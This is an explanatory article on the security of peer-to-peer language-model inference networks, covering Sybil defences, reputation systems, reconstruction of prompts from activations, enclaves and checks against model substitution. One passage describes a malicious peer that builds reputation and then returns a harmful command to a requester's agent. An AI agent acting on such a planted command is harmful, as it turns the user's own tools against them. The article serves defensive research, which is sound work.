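To join, a node applies to a single service called the Authorizer. The Authorizer can check that the node has enough memory and a fast enough connection, that it runs an unmodified copy of the client, that other peers can reach it, and which account it belongs to. The operator can turn each check on or off. The node then downloads the current state of the model while it waits in a queue, and the Authorizer assigns it to whichever group of layers is short of machines. Finally, the Authorizer gives the node a signed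 credential containing the node's identity, its public key and an expiry time.

After that, nodes check one another without contacting the Authorizer. Each presents its credential. The other verifies the Authorizer's signature, then runs a handshake to confirm that the node holds the matching private key, so a copied credential is useless without that key. Credentials expire quickly, so the operator removes a node by refusing to renew its credential. A separate monitor compares the nodes in the network with the admission records and flags any that shouldn't be there.

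This replaces trust in hundreds of strangers with trust in one operator. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless in the sense that anyone could apply, but they also write that it "was not decentralized" and that it needed machines belonging to Pluralis, the company behind it. Pluralis could change the entry requirements at any moment. If the Authorizer stayed offline for long enough, every credential would expire.

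The four checks also don't establish that two accounts belong to two people. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for an authority to ensure that they do. In practice, someone has to check people manually or in person, which is expensive and can become a bottleneck. The authority also has to find and revoke lost or stolen identities.

Some networks implicitly depend on an authority. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that derives each node's identity partly from its internet address, and so relies on the organisations that allocate addresses. SwarmLLM's check for crowded address blocks relies on them in a similar way. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, weakens such checks because it commonly gives a single home more addresses than exist in all of IPv4, the older system.

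### Work and stake

Networks can also require computational work for each identity. In Douceur's version, A sends each newcomer a random number y, and the newcomer has to find values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined together ends in n zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, while A can check the result with a single hash. A faster machine can support more identities, so a puzzle hard enough to limit F's owner to a few may exclude old laptops altogether. A also has to repeat the test, or F can reuse the same card for the next identity. Honest nodes use electricity on these tests too.

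Stake replaces computing power with a deposit. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) built WWW.Serve, a network in which nodes earn credits by answering requests and spend them by passing requests to others. A node puts some of its credits at stake, and the network picks workers at random in proportion to their stakes:

p_i = s_i / Σ_j s_j

Here s_i is the stake of node i and p_i is its chance of getting the next request. If F stakes 100 of the 1,000 credits staked in the whole network, it gets 10% of the requests. If its owner splits those credits evenly among ten identities, each gets 1%, so the owner still gets 10% in total and would have to stake more credits to get a larger share. A new node with no stake is never chosen, so it has to get its first credits from somewhere other than serving requests. If the network gave credits to every new node, F's owner could collect them by creating fake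 nodes.

In WWW.Serve, a node's stake controls how often it works, and duels are used to encourage good answers. For a small share of requests, two workers answer, and judges drawn in proportion to stake pick the better answer. The loser forfeits part of its stake. Wang and colleagues prove that good nodes gain a growing share of the total stake, but the proof assumes that those nodes earn more on average than the rest. That assumption is demanding under their own model, which gives a node a ½(1 + q_i − Q̄) chance of winning a duel, where q_i is its chance of giving a good answer and Q̄ is the network's average. A node with q = 0.9 is therefore only 20 percentage points more likely to win than one with q = 0.5. If 5% of requests become duels, the better node earns on average an extra 1% (0.05 × 0.2) of the combined reward and penalty per request. Running the better model is profitable only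 if the reward and penalty together exceed 100 times its extra cost per request.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the incentive rewarded better models. Nodes running Qwen3 models with 8 billion, 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters won 57%, 53% and 39% of their duels, respectively, and those with larger models earned credit faster. Nodes with faster graphics cards also earned more credit with the same model because they served more requests, so a large balance may reflect speed as much as quality.

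The system also needs a shared ledger so that nodes can't spend the same credits twice. A WWW.Serve transaction becomes final once a majority of peers confirm it. If the network counts every identity as a peer, F's owner can create enough identities to form a majority and rewrite the balances that the stakes depend on. Weighting confirmations by stake would prevent this, but it would give the richest nodes control of the ledger. SwarmLLM's nodes keep credit accounts, but each node creates its own balance and no credit has ever moved between two nodes as payment, so the developers don't let balances affect anyone's service.

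### Social links

An attacker can create identities much more easily than friendships with honest people. Suppose that A lets B spend up to €20 on its behalf, and B lets the attacker's node, E, spend €5 of that. The attacker can create a thousand nodes behind E and have them praise one another, but together they can't get more than €5 through that link. *AgentValve* applies this idea to payments between agents. The possible loss depends on how much credit honest participants have extended to the attacker's identities in total, however many identities there are.

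An honest person who knows nobody on the network still starts with no allowance. The limit on losses also depends on how carefully people choose their links. If B's owner raises E's allowance after a few pleasant chats, A could lose more too, without ever having agreed to it.

### EigenTrust

Reputation systems build links from past behaviour instead of friendship. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed the best-known one for file-sharing. Each peer i counts its satisfactory and unsatisfactory downloads from peer j and takes the difference, s_ij. It then divides its positive scores by their total:

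c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

Each peer has exactly one unit of trust to distribute, so a hostile peer can't give its accomplices a million points each. The drawback is that peer i assigns zero trust both to a peer with a bad record and to one it has never met.

The network then computes one score per peer from all these ratings:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

C is the table of all the c_ij, and t is the list of final scores, which add up to 1. The product Cᵀt adds up the ratings each peer received, weighted by the scores of the peers that gave them. The list p divides one unit of trust among peers that the network trusts from the start, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight p gets. A peer's score is the share of time a walker would spend there if it moved from peer to peer by following ratings, but jumped back to a pre-trusted peer with probability a at each step. The network computes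 the scores by starting with t = p and applying the formula repeatedly. With 1,000 simulated peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Suppose B splits its trust equally between C and D. C gives all its trust to B. D has had good answers from B and E, and gives each of them half. E and F, which have the same owner, give all their trust to each other. With a = 0.2 and B as the only pre-trusted peer, the first round leaves 0.2 with B and gives 0.4 each to C and D. Further rounds produce the first column below. The other columns use the same ratings and change only p.

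| Node | Start with B | Start with B and F equally | Start with F |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0 |
| C | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0 |
| D | 0.154 | 0.077 | 0 |
| E | 0.171 | 0.308 | 0.444 |
| F | 0.137 | 0.346 | 0.556 |

If the network starts with F, all three friends score zero. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few of them, such as the network's designers. So whoever chooses p is an authority in this system too. If A instead chose B as its own pre-trusted peer and computed its own scores, it would get a personal ranking rather than one for the whole network.

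Even in the first column, E ranks above C and D because it receives trust through D's good rating, and E and F then pass that trust back and forth. With a = 0, the walker would eventually reach E and never leave the pair, so E and F would end up with all the trust. With a = 0.2, they have 0.31 between them, and that total would stay the same if their owner added a thousand more identities that rated only one another. If D withdrew its rating of E, both would fall to zero. As with social links, the number of fake identities matters less than the trust they get from outside.

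In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, hostile peers that acted independently made up as much as 70% of the network, yet only about 10% of downloads were fake or broken, mostly because of honest users' mistakes. The result depends on the network computing the scores correctly. Because a peer could misreport its own score, the secure version has several other peers compute it and takes the majority result. A coordinated group with more than 40% of the network could influence that vote. Kamvar and colleagues consider this unlikely unless the group consists of Sybil identities, which they suggest preventing by making it harder to join the network. EigenTrust therefore still needs one of the other defences.

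Ratings are also less reliable for language models than for files. A user who downloads the wrong song notices within seconds. If E's summary of the lease gives the wrong notice period, A's owner may rate it highly and discover the mistake a year later.

### Fresh starts and delayed attacks

A node with a bad reputation can discard its key and return as a newcomer, which researchers call whitewashing. EigenTrust discourages this by giving newcomers a score of zero. To let them prove themselves, it sends 10% of requests to peers with that score, but F's owner could fill that group with fake identities and receive nearly all of those requests. In Jia and colleagues' system, a newcomer's score of 0.5 is better than that of a node that has misbehaved for a long time, so the system imposes the 100-cycle wait to remove that advantage.

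A node can also behave well until an attack is worth more than its reputation. With the score Jia and colleagues use, that reputation can outlast many rounds of misbehavior. For each peer they keep a count α of good outcomes and a count β of bad ones, both starting at 1. After every round they multiply both counts by 0.95 and add 1 to the appropriate one, and the score is α / (α + β). A peer that has behaved perfectly for a long time has α close to 20 and β close to zero. If it then misbehaves in every round, its score after n rounds is about 0.95ⁿ, so it takes 14 rounds to fall below 0.5, the score of a newcomer. Multiplying by 0.8 instead would reduce that to four rounds, but a single failure, which honest nodes also have, would then lower an excellent node's score from 1 to 0.8.

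An attacker can avoid a drop in reputation by dividing the work among several peers. Kamvar and colleagues describe a group in which some peers share only genuine files and use the reputation they earn to recommend other peers that share only fakes. Users who download from the first set have nothing to report, so raters would have to judge these peers by whom they recommend as well as by what they share.

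A is most at risk when one request is worth far more than the others. E could correctly answer 50 trivial questions with little effort, then respond to the 51st request with a harmful command for A's agent. *AgentValve* describes the equivalent risk with money, where an attacker who can inflate a provider's reputation can cause unlimited losses if the amount a client will pay grows with that reputation. A fixed limit on what any peer may do, whatever its score, also limits the damage from peers with the best records.

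## What a peer can read

A peer can copy a prompt without changing its answer, so ratings based on answers never reveal the copying. If E's owner keeps a copy of the lease, E's summaries stay just as good and its reputation keeps rising. A's owner therefore has to decide, before sending anything, what E may read.

### Workers, relays and gossip listeners

After the handshake, A and E encrypt everything they send each other, so someone watching the café's network sees only scrambled bytes. But E has to decrypt the prompt, because an ordinary model can't compute on encrypted text. The lease is then in E's memory, where E's owner can normally read it, and the program may also write it to a log. In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) design a market for computing on strangers' graphics cards and assume that a worker's owner can read the prompts it receives.

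Encryption also leaves the size and timing of packets visible. Many programs send a reply a few tokens at a time, so an observer can measure a series of pieces. *Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes network side-channel attacks on interactive language-model services.

A relay's operator, who already knows which two nodes are talking, can make the same measurements. A gossip listener isn't on the path, so it sees neither the prompt nor the traffic, but Mesh LLM's gossip includes the models people request. A request for a model trained on medical or legal text hints at the prompt's subject, and in a network of six nodes it isn't hard to guess who sent it.

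Checking a worker's output can expose the prompt to more parties. Lin and Zhang keep prompts and outputs out of their market's public log, but an auditor may need the original input to run the job again. In that case, the service stores the input, with restricted access, until the dispute period ends, which is seven days in their main example.

Some networks hide the sender instead. In *GenTorrent* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2025), A encrypts its prompt, cuts the ciphertext and the key into fragments, and sends each fragment through three other users' machines. The worker can rebuild the prompt from enough fragments, for example any three out of four, while a relay with only one can't read anything. The worker reads the whole prompt but doesn't learn A's internet address. For a lease, this anonymity helps little because the tenant's name and street are on the first page. If F's owner runs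 machines on three of the four paths, they could also rebuild the prompt without being the worker.

### Reconstructing a prompt from activations

Split inference seems to avoid the problem, because a node in the middle of the chain receives only activations, which are long lists of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the usual assumption that nobody can turn activations back into words. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) counts exo, a peer-to-peer program for consumer devices, among the systems that don't treat privacy as a primary design goal.

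The assumption is false in theory. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The activations therefore contain the whole prompt, though the proof alone doesn't make it computationally easy to recover.

Recovering a prompt from its activations takes little computation because the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. An attacker can therefore work out the prompt one token at a time. Llama 3 has more than 120,000 possible tokens, so a 50-token prompt could be any of about 120,000⁵⁰ texts, but going token by token leaves at most about 120,000 candidates per position, or about 6 million in total. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reduced this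 to about 100 candidates per position by using a language model to try likely tokens first. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took around two minutes.

*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the arrangement closest to Petals, in which several participants divide a large model by layers. One participant recorded the activations it received but did its share of the computing correctly, so the others saw nothing wrong. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer prompts, and *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) tested newer models whose first five layers stayed on the user's machine. In all three papers the attacker had the model's weights, which is realistic because peer-to-peer networks mostly run models that anyone can download.

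In *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025) assumed a less informed attacker, which doesn't know the weights on other people's nodes but can send its own prompts through the network and see which activations come back. The attack works because each activation depends much more on the token at its position than on earlier tokens, so activations for the same token tend to cluster.

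| Attack | Model | Layers before the attacker | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 26 | 99.7–100% of prompts, without an error |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama 65B | 60 | 88% of tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | About half | One 4,112-token medical prompt, token-matching score (F1) 87 out of 100 |
| Fan and Wang | Qwen3 8B | 5 | Over 99% of tokens |
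| Luo and colleagues | Llama 3.2, Phi-3.5, GPT-2, BERT | Various | Over 90% with unlimited queries, typically over 50% with few |

The rows use different measures and texts, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. Thomas and colleagues cut their main test prompts to 50 tokens, though they report similar results in a small trial with prompts of more than 200 tokens.

A reconstruction can score highly and still get the most sensitive words wrong. In the 60-layer test, Qu and colleagues fully recovered only 66% of names and key terms. In one airline review, nearly every sentence came back intact, but flight JP650 became "pp250". A tenant's surname might be garbled in the same way, while the clauses around it stayed readable.

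How much a peer can recover also depends on the kind of text. In *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026), one attack on activations from the sixth layer of GPT-2, a small older model, recovered every token of clinical notes written from a template, but only 65% of computer code and 63% of Wikipedia text. Leases consist largely of standard clauses, so they may be closer to the clinical notes. Sending a scan instead wouldn't necessarily help, since *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) presents attacks that reconstruct images from a split model's internal data.

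The owner of the node with the last layers can read the reply without an attack. In Mesh LLM, that node picks each token, so its owner can collect them. If A asks for a summary of the lease, the owner gets the summary in plain text. To prevent this, A would have to keep the final layers as well as the first ones.

### Noise, permutation and layers at home

The simplest defence is to add random noise to the activations before sending them. The next node has to compute with the same noisy numbers, so noise that hinders an attacker also degrades the model's output. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of tokens when the noise was strong enough to damage the generated text. In Fan and Wang's test on the smallest Qwen3 model, about 95% of the reconstructed tokens were correct under moderate noise. Ten times as much noise reduced this to 4%, but also made the model's answers much worse.

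Rounding the activations to fewer bits has a similar drawback. Qu and colleagues found that 8 bits per number barely hindered the attack, and that 4 bits hindered it but badly damaged the text.

Running the first layers on its own machine gives A slightly more protection, since the activations it sends then look less like the original words. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that, with no other defence, an attacker recovered 85% of the tokens in medical text after 4 layers of Llama 2 7B and 81% after 16. Extra layers helped more when Fan and Wang also set half of the activations to zero. Moving from two local layers to seven then reduced the share of the prompt they recovered from 99% to 70%. But each layer A keeps uses memory, and A joined the network because it was short of it.

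Another idea was to shuffle the activations. Fifty items can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, far too many to try, and the model's structure allows a node to do much of its work on shuffled data. *PermLLM* (2024) combined shuffling with cryptography and needed about three seconds per token for a model with 6 billion parameters. In December 2024, *CENTAUR* stated that no existing work had broken such a scheme. Within six months, Thomas and colleagues broke three of them, including PermLLM. An attacker can compute the activations for a candidate word and look for a match among the shuffled ones, so it doesn't have to guess the arrangement. The conference version of their work, *Hidden No More*, reports that the attack also works against various noise-based defences.

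In *Cascade*, the same team (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) proposed a replacement that divides the tokens among several nodes so that none receives the whole prompt. They describe it as orders of magnitude faster than existing schemes. On an open network, one person may own several of those nodes, so this defence would also need a solution to the Sybil problem.

Two newer defences choose their changes more carefully. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* adds small trained modules to the layers on the user's device, which slow the whole system by 5.6–8.4%. It reports that attacks were less accurate against this defence than against any other that left the model usable. Fan and Wang's PriPert calculates which small changes would most damage a reconstruction. In the one example they print, the strongest setting turned the recovered prompt into gibberish, and the model still answered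 the question properly.

Both are recent, and permutation also looked safe until somebody designed an attack for it. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, one defence pushed an attacker that didn't know about it below the score of simple guessing, but that is little evidence of how it would do against an attacker that did know. On an open network, F's owner can download the same program as everyone else and study its defences.

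Cryptography can in principle let nodes compute without seeing the prompt. But according to Thomas and colleagues, the usual methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, so a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take hours. Qu and colleagues reported their attack to the developers of Petals and LocalAI and gave them 60 days before publication. They advised users to keep sensitive information out of prompts or to work only with participants they trust.

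### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, lets a worker decrypt the prompt while keeping it from the worker's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading it. A also needs evidence that the enclave exists and runs the right program. Attestation provides it in roughly these steps:

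1. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The code generates a key pair whose private half never leaves the enclave.
3. A sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns a report containing the measurement, that number and the new public key. It signs the report with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash of a program it accepts.
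5. If both match, A encrypts the lease so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it.

The random number rules out replies recorded earlier, as in the handshake. Including the public key in the report stops E from getting the lease by showing a genuine report from someone else's machine.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a prototype of such a system with an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics card, and an AMD server processor. Both parts need protection, because the processor handles the text before the card does. Attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. After that, the system answered 22% fewer queries per second with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3% fewer with a 32-billion-parameter one, because the larger model spends more of its time computing and less moving encrypted data. The prototype has had no outside security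 audit.

A's owner still has to trust Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips and their firmware. The demonstration also required trust in Microsoft's Azure, which supplied closed-source code for the virtual machine. A matching measurement shows only that the machine runs a particular program. That program will pass attestation even if it saves every prompt to a server, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published hash.

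In a network of enclaves, someone also has to maintain the list of accepted programs. AttestMesh's *Security model* describes a network in which each node's keys exist only inside an attested machine running approved code. Its developers say the gateway carrying the traffic can drop or delay messages but can't read them. They ask users to trust the hardware, the service that derives the keys, a public blockchain and the owner of the cluster, who decides which programs to approve. According to the developers, a malicious owner couldn't read existing traffic but could approve bad code later.

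Enclaves are still vulnerable to physical attacks. Someone with the machine on a workbench can attach a probe between the processor and its memory. The data there is encrypted, but patterns in it may still reveal something. Other side channels, such as timing, shared caches and power use, may reveal information about the enclave's work to other programs on the machine. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can even forge reports for a machine that has no enclave. These attacks take skill and equipment. A data centre can also restrict who gets near its machines, whereas a peer's owner has the machine at home and as much time as they like.

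### Darkbloom's Macs

The H100 was the first graphics card with this kind of protection, and the gaming cards and laptops in most peer-to-peer networks lack it. Darkbloom, a service that runs models on other people's Macs, relies on Apple's security features instead. It promises that a Mac's owner can't read the prompts, even with full administrator rights.

According to Darkbloom, macOS blocks debuggers from attaching to the program running the model and stops other programs from reading its memory or inserting code. The owner can turn off this protection only by restarting the Mac, which ends the program and clears its memory. Attestation with each Mac's security chip is meant to show that these settings are on, and Darkbloom's coordinator checks the hash of the worker's program before sending it any requests.

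Darkbloom depends on macOS to enforce its rules, whereas the hardware in Biderman and colleagues' system encrypts memory against the operating system. A flaw in macOS that gave the Mac's owner deeper access could therefore expose the prompts, and so could a bug in Darkbloom's own program. Darkbloom claims that the only remaining attack is to probe the memory chips inside Apple's processor package, so its claim is too strong. Darkbloom also compares the remaining physical risk to that of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some Siri requests. But Apple keeps those machines in its own data centres, while the owner of a Darkbloom Mac, who is not supposed to see the prompts, has physical access to it.

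Users must also trust the central coordinator, which handles each request in readable form before re-encrypting it for the chosen Mac. Darkbloom runs the coordinator inside an AMD enclave and says that its logs contain request numbers, model names, token counts and times, but no prompts or replies. A user who accepts all this is trusting Apple, AMD and Darkbloom instead of an unknown Mac owner. That may well be an improvement, although Darkbloom is so far the only source for most of these claims.

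### Data tiers

Since no single method protects every prompt at a reasonable cost, the practical answer is to sort the material before sending it. Lin and Zhang divide jobs into three tiers. Public jobs may go to outside workers if the requester explicitly agrees, while sensitive jobs stay on machines that the requester trusts or that the service's operator runs. A confidential tier, for attested machines, would open only once that technology has matured. For node A, the tiers might look like this:

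| Material | Where A can send it | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Published tenancy law, a blank lease form | Any node, including E and F | Any worker's owner |
| The signed lease | B, or a model split across A, C and D | The owner of each node that takes part |
| Bank details, notes for a dispute with the landlord | Nowhere, or an attested machine whose program A's owner accepts | Nobody else, unless the enclave or its program fails |

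The second row treats a split model like a whole one. A's owner should include C and D only if they would be happy to show both friends the lease, because either friend could probably reconstruct it. B's owner and any malware on B's laptop can read the lease directly.

Both the question and the document need a tier. If A sends E a page of public law and asks whether a tenant two months behind on rent can be evicted, the sensitive information is in the question. A can lower the tier of some material by replacing names, addresses and amounts with placeholders, or by sending a single clause. But an unusual clause can still identify a building, and a worker given only one clause may miss an exception elsewhere in the lease.

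Agents make sorting harder because they assemble their own prompts. To answer a question about the notice period, A's agent might include the whole lease, earlier messages and a neighbouring file that contains a password. A's software therefore has to check the complete prompt just before it leaves the machine, and before choosing a worker. Mesh LLM automatically chooses the strongest model regardless of whether the prompt contains a blank form or a signed lease.

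## Checking that a peer ran the model it claims

Tenancy law is public, so A can send a page of it to E, a stranger's node, and ask for an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters. E returns a fluent paragraph. If E's owner had used a model a quarter of the size, the paragraph would probably look much the same, and the job would have used less memory and electricity. When a worker answers with a different or cheaper model than the one requested, researchers call it model substitution.

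Most of their work concerns companies that sell access to models, but a peer has the same opportunity. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, define what an honest service owes its customer. For every prompt x,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

Here M* is the model the customer asked for, S is whatever answered, D measures the distance between their distributions of answers, and ε is a small tolerance. The definition compares distributions because models pick tokens partly at random, so an honest worker can give different answers to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues add a second condition, that the bill matches the published price for the tokens used.

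### Cheaper ways to answer

E's owner can also keep the requested model and save computing resources in other ways. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the usual methods: storing the weights in fewer bits, skipping layers, using fewer experts, dropping earlier parts of the prompt, accepting a small model's guesses without having the large model check them, and returning a stored answer to a similar question. A worker can also cut the reply short or invent one. Shortening the prompt is especially risky with a long statute, because an exception may come many pages after the rule it modifies.

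Workers also get the computation wrong by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites tests of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2. Some matched a reference copy only 61–72% of the time on a coarse measure of tool calls. The paper also cites a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the company's software from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. A check on the output can reveal such faults, but not whether the worker meant to cheat.

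The requester and worker have to agree on what counts as the model before anyone can check it. A name isn't enough, since the 4-bit and 16-bit versions share it, and a Mesh LLM node that holds only some of a model's experts uses the same name too. In the market that Lin and Zhang propose, each job comes with a signed record of the hash of the weights, the software versions, the sampling settings and the maximum length.

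### Why an honest replay can differ

The obvious check is replay, in which someone with a trusted copy of the model reruns the job and compares the two texts. The texts often differ even when the worker was honest.

Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each step rounds down, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Graphics cards order long sums differently depending on the type of card, the software and how many other requests are in the same batch. In mixture-of-experts models, other people's requests can even affect which experts handle a token. These differences are tiny, but sometimes two tokens are almost equally likely, and then two runs of the same model can pick different tokens and continue from different texts.

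Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times. It produced 80 different replies, even though the software always chose the most likely token instead of picking at random. Special software can make every run identical if the model, program and hardware stay the same, but they can't all stay the same across a network of MacBooks and gaming PCs.

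### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to catch a wrong model while tolerating rounding differences. It relies on how most software picks a token. The model's last layer gives every possible token a number called a logit, which is higher for more likely tokens. The software adds random noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the worker and verifier use the same seed, the worker has almost no freedom in choosing its tokens. The requester should pick the seed, since otherwise the worker could try many seeds until one led to the answer its operator wanted.

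The check then works like this:

1. The worker returns its reply.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole reply into its own trusted copy of the model. Because the text already exists, the copy can process all the tokens in parallel, often three to five times as fast as generating them.
3. At each position, the verifier adds the noise from the shared seed to its own logits and finds the token it would have picked, t̂. It compares this with t*, the token in the worker's reply:

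   δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

Here ℓ is the verifier's logit for a token, g is the noise for that token and T is the temperature, which controls how much the noise counts. If the verifier and the worker picked the same token, δ is zero.
4. The verifier caps the largest scores, averages the scores over many tokens and flags the worker if the average exceeds a threshold. It sets the threshold beforehand by running the agreed model on the kinds of hardware it accepts.

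Suppose the next word is the number of months' notice a tenant must give. With the noise added, the verifier's totals are 5.2 for "three", 5.1 for "two" and 1.3 for "six". If E wrote "two", the score is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If E wrote "six", the score is 3.9, which suggests a different model or a different seed.

The main tests used three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and 2,000 prompts. Over 98% of the tokens from honest runs matched the verifier's exactly. When the worker secretly used 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, Token-DiFR detected this within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well the scores separate honest from dishonest work, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect because they leave more than 95% of the tokens the same. When the worker stored its cache of intermediate results in 8 bits, the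 verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The honest runs in these tests came from two types of Nvidia data-centre card. When the threshold had to accept both types, the standard score could no longer reliably detect the smallest changes to the 30-billion-parameter model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Running that model honestly in a different program produced deviations about as large as the 8-bit cache did, and Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main results. Honest runs on a peer-to-peer network with Macs, gaming cards and several programs would probably vary more, and a threshold high enough to accept them all would also let more cheating through.

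The average can also hide one altered word. In a reply of 300 tokens, the 3.9 for "six" adds only 0.013 to the average. The tokens after "six" can all match, because the verifier judges each one as a continuation of what E wrote. Karvonen and colleagues describe variants that give more weight to rare, large deviations, which would help with "six". They wouldn't help with "two", which is also the wrong notice period but has a deviation small enough to look like rounding.

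A can't run this check alone because the model doesn't fit on its laptop, which is the only reason it asked E for help. B could run the check if it had the model, but then A could have asked B instead of E. Token-DiFR is therefore most useful to someone who replays a small sample of E's work and draws conclusions about the rest.

### Activation fingerprints

Two slightly different computations usually pick the same token, so tokens reveal little about which computation produced them. The activations differ even when the tokens match, so some methods compare activations instead. In TOPLOC, the worker sends the 128 largest values from the model's final hidden layer in compressed form, and the verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and checks whether it gets the same values. In Activation-DiFR, both sides use the same random projection to reduce the thousands of activations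 at each position to a handful of numbers. The projection roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart still produce numbers that are far apart.

Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, and it needed 25–75% less data than earlier fingerprints. They also detected 4-bit weights from TOPLOC's data, but they report that TOPLOC's original threshold, which is the same for every model, misses such changes.

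A matching fingerprint shows that the claimed model could have processed the text, but not that it wrote it. E could write the reply with a small model, or its owner could type it, and then E could run the finished text through the large model once and send the genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues report that processing a finished text can be three to five times as fast as generating it, so a cheater might save a good part of the computation, although they argue that this saves none because the large model still has to run. The extra run is little trouble for someone who wants to plant a false answer. Token-DiFR would usually catch the small model's text, because many of its words would differ from those the large model would generate with the given seed.

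*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related scheme in which the worker commits to its activations before the verifier picks which parts to inspect. A commitment is a short value, like a hash, that prevents the worker from changing the data afterwards. The scheme added about 1% to the worker's time on LLaMA2, and the verifier needs no graphics card. Baser and colleagues caution that checking the commitments doesn't establish where an output came from.

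### Tests that need only the answers

Some tests work without the worker's help. Karvonen and colleagues describe Model Equality Testing as collecting many answers from both the worker and a trusted copy of the model, then measuring whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. A rank-based test needs only one answer per prompt from the worker, plus about 100 from the trusted copy. The tester looks up how highly the trusted model ranks the worker's tokens. If the worker is running the same model, the resulting statistics are spread evenly.

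The tester can also calculate how likely the worker's tokens are, on average, under the trusted model. This test needs no shared seed, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantisation. It is also easy to fool. When they adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average matched that of the genuine one, the test did little better than guessing.

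These tests measure how a worker usually behaves, so they provide little evidence about any particular answer. E could use the right model for 49 requests and a smaller one for the fiftieth. Song points out that the text alone doesn't reveal rare substitutions. E's owner might also recognise the test prompts and use the right model for those.

Stronger evidence requires the worker to take part. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers can't on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider. Peers may be better placed than a company's customers, because the network's developers can build a check into the program that every node runs, and requesters can turn down workers that don't offer it.

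### Cryptographic proofs in late 2026

A cryptographic proof lets the requester check a computation without repeating it or having the weights. The worker first publishes a commitment to the weights. After each job, it expresses the computation as a huge system of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. The requester checks random combinations of these equations, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

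In 2024 this was too slow to be practical. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the best-known system of the time, zkLLM, took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A reply needs a pass for every token.

Proofs have since become much faster. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026 (Infobae, *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system from the company MoonMath.ai. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) saves time by proving only part of each computation. Song's FlashProve-Next, which despite its name is by an independent researcher, does the same.

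| System | Model | Time to prove | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | About 9 s per proof in batches of 24, on one data-centre card | By default, one token that follows up to 1,024 tokens of text |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, on one workstation card | The whole reply, including the random choices and where it stops |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 21 minutes, on a server with 2 TB of memory | 5 of the computation's 163 blocks |
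| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.5 minutes, on one workstation card | Random samples of the computation and of the tokens |

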